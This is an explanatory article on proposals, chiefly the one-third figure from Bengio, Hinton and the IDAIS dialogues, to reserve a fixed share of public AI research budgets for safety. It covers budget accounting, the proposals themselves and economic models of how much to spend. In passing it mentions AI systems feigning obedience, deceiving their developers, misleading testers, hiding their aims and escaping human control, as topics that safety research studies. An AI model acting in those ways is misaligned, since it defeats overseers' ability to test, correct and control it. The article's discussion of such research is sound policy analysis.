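# Proposals to reserve a fixed share of public AI research budgets for safety

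## What it means to reserve a share of AI research money for safety

Governments pay for research on artificial intelligence (AI) through grants to universities, contracts with companies and the budgets of their own laboratories. Some of that money goes to AI safety research, which aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The rest pays for other work, from new training methods to AI tools for medicine and farming. Since 2023 prominent AI researchers have proposed that funders fix the share for safety in advance. In the best-known version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on public funders and major technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use.

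It is hard to check whether a given share of public AI research money has been reserved for safety. The answer depends on whose budget it is, what counts as safety, and when the money is counted, because the amount can change between a vote in parliament and a payment to a university.

### Safety research and capability research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better. The clearest example is training a bigger model with more computing power. Another is work on planning and reasoning. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress on federal computing research, lists this work under the first of the US government's AI research priorities.

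Safety research includes studying what goes on inside a model (interpretability), testing whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, and developing methods for catching a system that gives false but convincing answers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) divided the field into work on helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, detecting hazards, making the models themselves less hazardous, and addressing risks in the wider system around them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It leaves out AI policy research, so under its definition a grant to study liability law for AI would not count toward a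 safety share.

Some research improves both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. All the leading labs use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's reason for doing so: to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Customers also pay for helpfulness. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) recounts that reward modelling, which is central to RLHF, began as a way to train agents in games and physics simulators more efficiently. A grant to improve RLHF could therefore count as either safety or capabilities funding. Researchers disagree about how to separate the two, and *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that developers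 can advertise capability gains as safety progress.

### Who decides where the public money goes

The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the manual that national statisticians follow, sets out the usual international rules for counting government research money. The total includes research the government funds, whether it is done by government laboratories, universities, companies, charities or bodies abroad. It excludes tax relief, such as a tax credit for an AI company.

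In the United States the total for AI came to about $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, by the National Science and Technology Council's tables, with an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. For a sense of scale, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in generative AI alone at $33.9 billion in 2024. (Investment is a wider thing than research spending, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

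Several bodies help decide how much public money goes to research. In the US, the executive branch prepares the President's budget, Congress acts on it, and the executive branch carries out the laws Congress passes (White House, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget, which does much of what a finance ministry does elsewhere, joins the White House science office in sending out a yearly memo on research priorities. The memo forecasts what the next budget request will favour, according to Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025). Congress can depart sharply from the request. The 2026 request proposed deep cuts to science agencies, but Congress largely kept core research funding in place, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress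 also doesn't vote on research as a single item. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) finds research money in 9 of the 12 regular appropriations bills.

After the budget vote, agencies turn their budgets into programmes and calls for proposals, and they usually ask a panel of experts which applications to fund. The UK government's *The Alignment Project*, for example, is a call for research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. Its awards typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and it has a team of expert advisers. Often nobody chooses between an interpretability project and a faster training method until this stage. The OECD cautions that a general budget may not show how research money is finally used, since much of it goes to agencies that pass it on. If a parliament set a safety share by law, its own budget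 papers might therefore not show how much money goes to safety.

### From the vote to the payment

Public money passes through stages, and US budget law has a separate word for each. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants for a stated purpose. The Congressional Budget Office, which supplies Congress with budget analysis, defines an obligation as a legally binding commitment, such as a signed contract. An outlay is the payment itself, for instance when an agency deposits grant funds in a recipient's account. If the agency does not commit the money within the period the law allows, often one year or a few, the money lapses. According to the US government's 2017 budget documents, Congress votes on the authority to enter into obligations, not directly on the outlays that follow.

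The OECD divides the same path into seven stages: early forecasts, ministries' requests, the proposal to parliament, the first vote, the final vote, obligations, and payments. It suggests basing final statistics on the final vote but lets countries use another stage if they do so consistently.

The size of a safety share can depend heavily on whether it is measured in appropriations, obligations or outlays. Suppose a legislature gives an agency 30 for safety research and 60 for other AI research. By the end of the year, the agency has signed safety grants worth 20 and committed all 60 of the rest. It has paid out 5 for safety and 30 for other work. The safety share is then 33 percent of appropriations, 25 percent of obligations and 14 percent of outlays, even though the agency has broken no promise. A new safety programme will probably tend to show a lower share at the later stages, because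 it has to call for proposals and find reviewers before it can sign any grants.

### Earmarks, targets, pledges and one-off sums

An earmark is money that a law or budget reserves for one purpose. (In American politics the word often means only money that individual members of Congress direct to special projects or localities, as in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The President’s FY27 Budget Request*.) The International Space Station has a strong earmark, which specifies the purpose, the years and the stage of spending it applies to. According to the website Legis1, which summarises a Congressional Research Service report, the law provides $1.25 billion for the station's operations and requires the government to obligate at least $250 million of it in each fiscal year from 2025 to 2029. Because the law sets an amount rather than a share, the government can't meet the requirement by cutting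 other programmes.

A policy target is an aim that a government announces without binding itself in law. If a science minister adopted the one-third figure in a strategy document, it would be a target, and missing it would cause the minister some embarrassment. It would become an earmark only when a statute or an adopted budget reserved the money.

Legislatures do not control pledges from private donors. OpenAI promised £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion to a set of causes that includes technical work on AI resilience. Neither pledge changes the share of any government's research budget that goes to safety.

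The Alignment Project's total funding of over £27 million is a one-off sum. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that applications have closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A one-off sum may pay for excellent research, but £27 million could be half of one budget or a negligible part of another, and it doesn't commit anyone to spending more the year after.

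### The share, and three ways to reach a floor

Write S for a funder's spending on AI safety research over some period and O for all its other AI research spending. Then

safety share = S / (S + O)

O includes more than capability research. For example, a grant to apply existing AI tools to crop forecasts belongs in O even if it makes no AI system more capable.

A floor is a minimum share. If the floor is f, the funder meets it when its safety spending, S, is at least f / (1 − f) times its spending on other AI research, O. With a floor of one third, for example, the funder must spend at least half as much on safety as on other AI research.

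A funder with S = 12 and O = 88 has a safety share of 12 percent. It can raise that share to one third in three ways. It can add 32 in new safety funding, since (12 + 32) / (100 + 32) = 1/3. It can keep the total at 100 and move about 21.3 from other research to safety, which brings safety to 33.3. Or it can keep safety funding at 12 and cut O to 24.

| What the funder does | Safety (S) | Other AI research (O) | Total | Safety share |
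|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 88 | 100 | 12% |
| Adds 32 of new safety money | 44 | 88 | 132 | 33.3% |
| Moves 21.3 within a fixed total | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3% |
| Cuts other research by 64 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33.3% |

All three changes satisfy the rule, but they lead to very different amounts of safety research, and under the last the funder buys no more than it did already. This is possible because a reserved share constrains the proportion of the budget spent on safety without guaranteeing any particular amount of research.

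Cuts to other research can raise the safety share in real budgets too. The National Science and Technology Council's figures show federal AI research funding falling from an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025 to $2.8 billion in the President's request for 2026. A safety programme that kept its budget through a cut of that size would see its share rise by almost half without hiring any more researchers. Growth in other research lowers the share. If the funder that added 32 later raised its other research from 88 to 110, its safety share would drop to about 29 percent even with every safety project still running.

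Someone who cares mainly about the balance between safety and capability might not mind if a government met the required share by cutting other AI research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of how one AI lab divides its computing power, assumes that learning about safety depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not the amount. That assumption looks weak for public grants. Twelve units of safety funding pay for the same researchers whatever happens to the other 88, and cutting public capability research would probably do little to slow capabilities down, given how much private money is going into AI. A government that wants more safety research could set a minimum amount as well as a percentage. In the example, a rule of "a third, and never less than 30" could not be met by cuts alone.

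### What a complete rule has to state

A rule needs to name the funder as well as the percentage. Reserving one third of the National Science Foundation's AI budget is different from reserving one third of all federal AI research money. The second would require a way to add up the National Science and Technology Council's figures for 20 reporting bodies and hold somebody responsible for the result.

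A fixed share needs a numerator, meaning a definition of safety research and a rule for classifying mixed projects. The OECD generally classifies research by its primary objective. For example, it counts a project to develop fuel cells for remote military posts as defence, even though the project draws on energy research. If the funder with S = 12 decided that an RLHF project worth 10, which it had counted as other research, was mainly aimed at safety, its safety share would rise from 12 to 22 percent.

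The total AI research budget is just as hard to define. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, separates "core AI" spending, where AI is the main subject, from "AI crosscut" spending, which is the AI part of programmes about something else. For 2024, core spending was $2.2 billion, and the two together came to $3.9 billion. Totals can differ even for a single agency. The National Science Foundation (NSF) put its own AI request for 2026 at $655 million, while NITRD's tables give it $517 million, including both core and crosscut. A $175 million safety programme would meet a one-third minimum on the smaller total but make up only 27 percent of the larger. Whether to count hardware is a similar problem. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reports that the White House has proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. If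 a purchase like that counts as research spending, it could sharply reduce safety's share for a year. The OECD's rules include capital spending in principle, with a warning that it varies widely from year to year and can distort comparisons.

Averaging over three years would smooth out a single large purchase, which is one reason to consider the period a rule covers. A rule also needs to specify the stage at which money is counted. A complete rule might read: at least one third of the money that the National Science Foundation obligates over fiscal years 2028 to 2030 for projects whose main subject is AI, excluding computer purchases, must go to projects whose main aim is on a published list of safety topics.

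## The proposals and what each one asks for

The published proposals are much less detailed than that sample rule. Most consist of a sentence or two in a longer statement about AI risk and don't specify an agency, a time period or a rule for counting mixed projects. Three of the best-known, an open letter and two conference statements from between October 2023 and March 2024, specify how much governments should spend. Several other figures that people quote alongside them apply only to companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that they devote a third of their computing power to safety.

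### The letter of October 2023

On 24 October 2023, a week before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, 24 researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, were listed first. The others included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

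Bengio and colleagues set the same one-third floor for major tech companies and public funders, and described that amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Just before this they had listed five research problems:

- Oversight and honesty: more capable systems get better at exploiting weak tests.
- Robustness: systems behave unpredictably in new situations or under attack.
- Interpretability: researchers can't yet see how large models reach their decisions.
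- Risk evaluation: developers often discover a model's abilities only during training or after release.
- Emerging challenges: future systems may fail in ways that researchers have so far seen only in theory, such as feigning obedience.

All five items on the list are technical. A study of whether a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants is surely research on "ethical use", but it doesn't clearly fit any of them.

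*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a longer version published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the one-third floor and the same two addressees. Bengio and colleagues asked for the money to go towards a longer list of research challenges, as well as towards safety and ethical use in general. They added inclusive development, which covers bias and the values of different populations, so the hiring study would now count. They also added tests of whether a model is aligned, methods of risk assessment, and resilience, meaning defences against AI-enabled threats such as cyberattacks and influence operations. A government that already pays for research on cyber defence might be able to count that work as a good part of its third without funding anything new.

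Besides grants, the *Science* version suggests spending the money on prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it. Both are reasonable ideas, but they are hard to count. If a government sets aside money for a safety prize and nobody wins it, the money appears in that year's appropriations but never in outlays.

In the longer version, the call for a third cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (reference 44), a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. A research agenda can help a funder choose what to fund, but it doesn't justify spending a third rather than a fifth. In the October 2023 version, the same agenda is reference 34 and follows the words "addressing these problems" in the sentence after the call, so it was probably meant to support the list of problems rather than the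 number.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In the same month, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin brought together scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for what became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and now works at Tsinghua. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the joint statement, which has 19 signatories, in English and Chinese.

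They asked leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and government agencies to fund safety and governance research by academics and non-profits "in at least the same proportion". They did not say which budget the agencies' share should be measured against. They probably meant an agency's whole AI research budget, but they could have meant only its extramural research, the work it pays outsiders to do. Suppose an agency spends $100 million on AI research, with $60 million going to universities and non-profits and $40 million to its own laboratories. A third of the whole budget is $33.3 million, more than half of what the universities and non-profits receive. A third of the extramural part is $20 million. On either reading, safety research in a government's own laboratories would not count, including in-house work at the UK AI Security Institute.

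The Chinese text uses a word for research funds (经费), so the developers' third is clearly a share of money. But the Chinese term for AI safety (人工智能安全) also covers AI security, as Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains. AI security includes protecting a model's data and the buildings where developers train it. An official working from the Chinese version could therefore count projects that one working from the English would leave out.

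IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, has the simplest wording. The signatories asked developers and public funders alike to put "at least one third of their AI R&D budget" into safety. This request leaves out the earlier references to ethics and governance and the comparison with capability funding. It appears under the heading of technical collaboration, so the signatories probably had technical research in mind, though they did not define safety.

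*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the IDAIS organisers' own account of the meetings, lists 24 signatories for Beijing, including the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. Signing a consensus statement doesn't commit a signatory's company to anything.

The letter and the two statements all endorse one third, but their signatories overlap, so they are not three independent endorsements. Together they have 48 signatories. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin, Dawn Song of Berkeley and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all three. Hinton signed the letter and the Beijing statement.

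Later dialogues did not repeat the one-third figure. At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the signatories proposed a series of international funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets the eventual size of these funds at "a significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending. This is less precise than a third, but the base is far larger than any one government's budget. As a rough guide to scale, one percent of private investment in generative AI in 2024 would be $339 million, though it is unclear whether one percent would count as "significant".

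The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive their developers. The IDAIS summary lists the meeting's three demands: safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries can verify, and work on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* also describes a call for red lines and safe-by-design research. Neither document mentions a share of spending.

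The fifth meeting in the series was held in London in April 2026 to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces its statement in full. The signatories asked governments to "fund sustained safety research" on safeguards against biological misuse and recommended public investment in the resilience of digital infrastructure, but gave no percentage for either. Perhaps a general funding target seemed out of place in a statement about particular attacks. The founders of the series were the same, so a change of personnel probably doesn't explain the missing percentage.

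### Lower figures, and shares of computing power

Two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin proposed a much lower figure, telling the China Development Forum that AI developers should put 10 percent of their funds into studying risk, according to the business news outlet Yicai. At a forum in Shanghai that July, he again proposed 10 percent, this time of AI R&D effort, for safety and security, according to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum.

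The change from "funds" to "R&D" could make the request much smaller. If a company spends $100 million, including $25 million on research, then 10 percent of its funds is $10 million, or 40 percent of its research budget, while 10 percent of its R&D is $2.5 million.

Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had also signed at both Ditchley Park and Beijing. At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, he asked whether AI shouldn't invest "10% or 15%" in safety, citing a claim he had heard that nuclear equipment makers spend 95 percent of their R&D on it. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) published the exchange in a partly machine-made translation, so the wording may not be exact. He put it as a question, and he may have meant the lowest share anyone could defend. Even so, two people who had signed for a third were suggesting less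 than half of that within weeks. They may have seen a third as an aspiration and 10 percent as something companies might accept.

At the July forum, Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported a higher share, a third of AI R&D for safety and assurance, Concordia AI reported. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described its "45-degree law", under which capabilities and safety should advance at roughly the same rate. The name comes from the 45-degree line that equal progress makes on a graph of safety against capability. The ratio applies to progress, though, and equal progress could take much more or much less than half the money.

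Bengio and Hinton may once have wanted more than a third. Hemmadi (2023) wrote in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that they had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. Hemmadi doesn't say when or where they argued this, so the claim rests on a single line in a news briefing.

Hinton's later figures are shares of companies' computing power. In June 2024 he said that companies should use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how an AI system might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. He doubted that any company would do this alone, but thought it "might be feasible" if all of them had to. In 2025 he told CBS that the share should be "like a third", according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.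 He wanted governments to compel the companies, and in neither interview did he ask public funders to reserve a share of their research money.

### A compute floor with auditors

The most detailed proposal for a fixed share also concerns companies. It appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to pace the technology. The paper sets out four options for slowing AI development by law. One would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to run finished models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research.

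The other 5 percent would go to capability research. The 25 percent for safety is a share of all the company's computing, including what it sells. Safety would therefore get 25 of the 30 percent that goes to research, or 83 percent of research computing. This makes the proposal far stricter than a one-third floor on research spending, even though 25 percent is less than a third.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, partly because a company knows much more about its own projects than the regulator does. It therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety allocation. A company could still use that allocation to improve its models, but it would have little reason to, because it would pay the whole cost of the computing and share the benefit with every competitor.

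A company that has to publish everything may also keep its best code out of its safety experiments to avoid leaking it, and experiments on outdated code are less useful. So the group suggests starting at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to advancing capabilities. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code apart from approved exceptions, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would see the full records. Once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research without much capability progress, the government would raise the floor to about 25 percent. The group also recommends a pilot at 5 to 20 percent.

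It also considers a rival scheme in which auditors would judge directly whether the work was safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from using the findings in its own models, and adjust the floor to match.

The publication rule probably wouldn't work for public grants, because it relies on a company's wish to keep its discoveries secret. Academics mostly want to publish theirs, so the rule wouldn't keep capability research, such as work on faster ways to train models, out of a university group's safety budget. A public funder could more easily borrow the low starting point and the auditors with access to full records.

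### The wordings compared

| Date | Who proposed it | Addressed to | Share | Of what | For what | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, first version | Major tech companies and public funders | At least 1/3 | AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use | None |
| Oct 2023 | Ditchley Park signatories | Leading AI developers | At least 1/3 | AI R&D spending | AI safety | None |
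| Oct 2023 | Ditchley Park signatories | Government agencies | "At least the same proportion" | Unclear | Academic and non-profit research on safety and governance | None |
| Mar 2024 | Beijing signatories | AI developers and government funders | At least 1/3 | AI R&D budget | Safety | None |
| Mar 2024 | Zhang Ya-Qin | AI developers | 10% | Funds; in July, AI R&D effort | Studying risk; in July, safety and security | None |
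| Mar 2024 | Zhang Hongjiang | The AI field | 10% or 15% | R&D spending, by implication | Safety | None |
| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, *Science* version | Major tech companies and public funders | At least 1/3 | AI R&D budget | Listed research challenges, safety and ethical use | None |
| June 2024 | Hinton | Companies | 20–30% | Computing resources | Research on loss of control | None |
| July 2024 | Ji Weidong | Unclear | 1/3 | AI R&D | Safety and assurance | None |
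| Sept 2024 | Venice signatories | States, philanthropists, companies and experts | "A significant fraction" | Global AI R&D spending | Independent research on safety and verification | None |
| 2025 | Hinton | Companies | About 1/3 | Computing power | Safety research | None |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project | Frontier AI companies, through US law | 5%, later about 25% | All computing power | Published safety research | Publication and outside auditors |

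The Ditchley Park signatories wanted independent audits of the most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues wanted independent scrutiny of companies' safety commitments. Neither group extended the idea to research budgets, so the last column is empty. A call to action doesn't need an audit plan, but a government that adopted the proposed share would have to write one.

A funder would also have to interpret the text. Bengio and colleagues described their minimum of one third for safety as "comparable" to capability funding. If every project were either safety or capability research, a funder that spent only the minimum on safety would spend twice as much on capabilities. The two are equal at one third only if the remaining third goes to something else, such as AI tools for hospitals. That plausibly describes a public funder with many applied programmes, but it is a poor description of a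 frontier AI company. "Comparable" may only mean that the amounts should be of similar size, or it may be left over from the one-to-one ratio that Hemmadi mentions, which would give safety half of the two combined. A funder that spent 34% on safety, 60% on capabilities and 6% on applications would meet the minimum but could still be criticised because 34% isn't comparable to 60%.

What counts as safety research makes a larger difference. Suppose a funder spends 100 on AI research, including 8 on technical safety, 6 on bias and fairness, 4 on AI governance and 10 on defences against AI-enabled attacks. On a narrow reading of the Beijing statement, its safety share is 8 percent. The Ditchley Park wording for governments also counts governance, which brings the share to 12 percent if all the money goes to universities and non-profits. The *Science* version also counts bias and defence research,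 which makes 24 percent, leaving aside whether governance counts. To reach one third, the funder would have to move about 25 from other research to safety on the narrowest count and about 9 on the broadest.

A share of computing power is not necessarily the same share of money. Suppose a laboratory spends 60 percent of its research budget on computing and 40 percent on salaries. If it gives safety a third of the computing and a tenth of the salaries, it spends 20 + 4 = 24 percent of the budget on safety. That meets Hinton's proposal for a third of computing power, but falls short of the third of the budget that the other proposals ask for. University grants probably go more on people than on computers, so a rule about computing power would not apply to most of that money.

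### How governments and companies responded

The letter got wide press coverage. Mukherjee (2023) reported it for Reuters on the day it came out, in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*, and put the demand for a one-third share in the opening sentence. The article includes objections to regulation in general, based on compliance costs and legal liability, to which Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. Nobody in the article argues for or against the one-third share.

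*The State of AI Safety in China* lists minimum funding levels for safety research among the topics Chinese experts had discussed by May 2024.

When CBS News asked the AI labs named in its story how much of their computing power went to safety research, all of them said safety was important, but none gave a number.

Governments had an early chance to respond at the November 2023 summit, where China and the other participating countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. It supports further research on frontier AI safety but sets no share of spending for it. In Beijing, the scientists took their request directly to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing their statement. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to IDAIS. The organisers' account of the meeting mentions red lines, existential risk and the need for international cooperation, but no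 promise of money.

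## Arguments and economic models for choosing a share

None of the proposals includes a reason for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half. There are good arguments for governments to spend more on safety research, but most don't specify an amount. A few economists have modelled how much more to spend, but their results are shares of national income or of one company's computing power, which don't convert well into a share of a public research budget.

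### Why companies underfund safety research

The usual economic argument is that safety knowledge is a public good. Once it is published, everyone can use it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Suppose a method for catching models that mislead their testers would cost 10 to develop, and would be worth 6 to each of five AI labs and 20 in total to everyone else. The method would be worth 50 overall, but no lab would develop it alone, because the lab would spend 10 to gain 6. If a government paid the 10, society would gain 40 after costs.

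The public-good argument also applies to a lot of capability research. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, makes the same point about spillovers (benefits that reach people outside the organisation that did the research) to argue for federal AI research in general. Its examples include neural networks and computer vision, which public money advanced and companies then turned into products. So the public-good argument on its own is a reason to fund basic AI research of every kind, and doesn't help much with dividing the money.

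The argument favours safety only with the added premise that much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people other than the company's owners and customers. Competition makes this worse. The economist Charles Jones said in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026) that each lab reasons that slowing down would change nothing, so it might as well stay in the race and try to be safer than the others. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. ARI, a US advocacy group, calls the slow progress of AI assurance (methods for checking that a system does what it should) a market failure, and argues that philanthropy is too limited to fix it. The US government accepted a version of this argument in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023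 Update* (2023), which directs federal money to research that other sectors won't take on alone, including new ways to reduce AI risks.

This is a convincing case for more public safety research than the market would provide, though it is stronger for some topics than for others. A company has strong reason to pay for research that stops its chatbot insulting customers, but much less reason to study how some future model, perhaps a competitor's, might hide its aims. A rule that counts both projects equally gives agencies no incentive to favour the one that companies neglect.

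### What someone has to believe to choose a third

A small piece of algebra shows what is at stake in picking one share over another. Take S and O again for spending on safety and on other AI research, with a fixed total, B. Suppose the value of the research is

a × ln(S) + b × ln(O)

where a and b measure how much each kind of research matters. The logarithm (ln) means that each extra million does less good than the last. The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good on either side, so a / S = b / O, and therefore

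best safety share = a / (a + b)

The share does not depend on the total budget, B, so under these assumptions a fixed share is the right kind of rule even as the budget grows. It equals one third when a is half of b. A supporter of one third therefore has to believe that raising safety funding by 1 percent does half as much good as raising all other AI research funding by 1 percent. For a share of one tenth, it would have to do one ninth as much good, and for one half, just as much.

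Nobody seems to have measured a or b, and reasonable people could choose almost any value for their ratio. The logarithmic form may also be wrong. Safety research may need laboratories and testing facilities that cost 30, and gain little from more money after that. The right share would then be 30 percent of a budget of 100 and 15 percent of a budget of 200, so no fixed percentage would be right for both.

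Supporters can also say that under a fixed share, safety funding rises with the AI research budget without a new vote. This is an advantage while budgets are rising, but the rule also cuts safety funding when they fall, even if the danger from AI hasn't fallen. One third of the estimated US federal total for 2025 would be $1.4 billion, and one third of the President's request for 2026 would be about $930 million. That is a drop of about a third, in a year when the danger presumably didn't fall by that much.

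A public research budget is a poor guide to how much safety research the world needs, because most of the AI that people worry about is built with private money. For every dollar the US government allocates to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data, companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI, according to an analysis quoted by Lawfare. Lawfare also notes that a national commission had called for $32 billion of non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, and that actual spending has been about a tenth of that. A one-third rule would have reserved about $10.7 billion for safety under the commission's plan and about $1.1 billion under the actual budget, even if private AI development were the same in both cases.

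Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, as a source of safety research funding that would track private activity better. If companies bought $100 billion of chips, a 1 percent tax would raise $1 billion, and the amount would rise as they bought more. The tax would keep the automatic growth that makes a ratio attractive but tie it to chip purchases, which are closer to the source of the risk.

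Finally, a simple number is easy to campaign on. "At least a third" fits in a headline, scientists from China and the United States can sign it without first agreeing on what counts as safety, and journalists can ask ministers whether the government is meeting it. These are good reasons to choose a round number, but they don't favor a third over a tenth or a half. The signatories may have chosen a third partly as an opening bid, high enough that a compromise would still be a large increase, though none of them has said so.

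### The nuclear comparison

Zhang Hongjiang claimed that makers of nuclear equipment spend 95 percent of their R&D budgets on safety but gave no source, so the figure is unverified.

The share of reactor research that counts as safety research depends heavily on the counting method, because nearly every part of a reactor affects safety somehow. Better fuel cladding, the metal casing around the fuel, makes a leak less likely and also lets the operator run the fuel for longer. A very high percentage is plausible if any project with a safety benefit counts in full, but the percentage would probably be much lower if only projects whose main aim is safety count. An AI company could also use the broader method and report most of its work on making models reliable as safety research.

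Even a well-documented 95 percent would be hard to apply to public AI research budgets. It would describe companies that sell a mature product and must satisfy a regulator before a plant can run, so safety research is part of the cost of making a sale. A public research funder doesn't sell anything, and its AI budget also pays for crop forecasts and medical imaging.

In testimony to Congress in 2023, Matheny, of the research organisation RAND, warned that a major AI accident in the United States could end the country's lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. On this view, safety research protects the value of everything else in the budget, so even somebody who cares only about capabilities should want a good deal of it. How much depends on the likely damage from an accident and on how far research would reduce the chance of one, both of which also matter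 in the economic models.

### Jones's model of spending as a share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

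In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured as a multiple of one year's consumption. Using deliberately low figures for effectiveness, risk and the value of life, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP.

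The full calculation gives much more. Jones's baseline has a 1 percent risk of extinction, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. On these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The answer moves a lot with the inputs:

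| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65.1 percent of the runs the best amount was at least 1 percent of GDP, and in 33.1 percent it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. (With the other inputs at their baseline values, a risk of 0.1 percent is low enough to make the answer zero.)

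These figures are shares of GDP, and they cover anything that reduces the risk, not only research. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so 1 percent of it is $290 billion. All federal AI research in 2024 came to $3.9 billion, or about 0.013 percent of GDP. Even if all of that went to safety, it would be less than a seventieth of the 1 percent that Jones thinks is justified in most cases.

Jones's model can't help anyone choose between reserving a tenth of the budget and reserving half. The best amount of safety spending was above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in only 1.8 percent of the runs, and the whole federal AI research budget is at the very bottom of that range. In nearly every run, the best amount was either nothing or far more than the entire budget. Someone who accepts Jones's inputs should want a much larger budget, and arguing about how to divide the present one would be a distraction.

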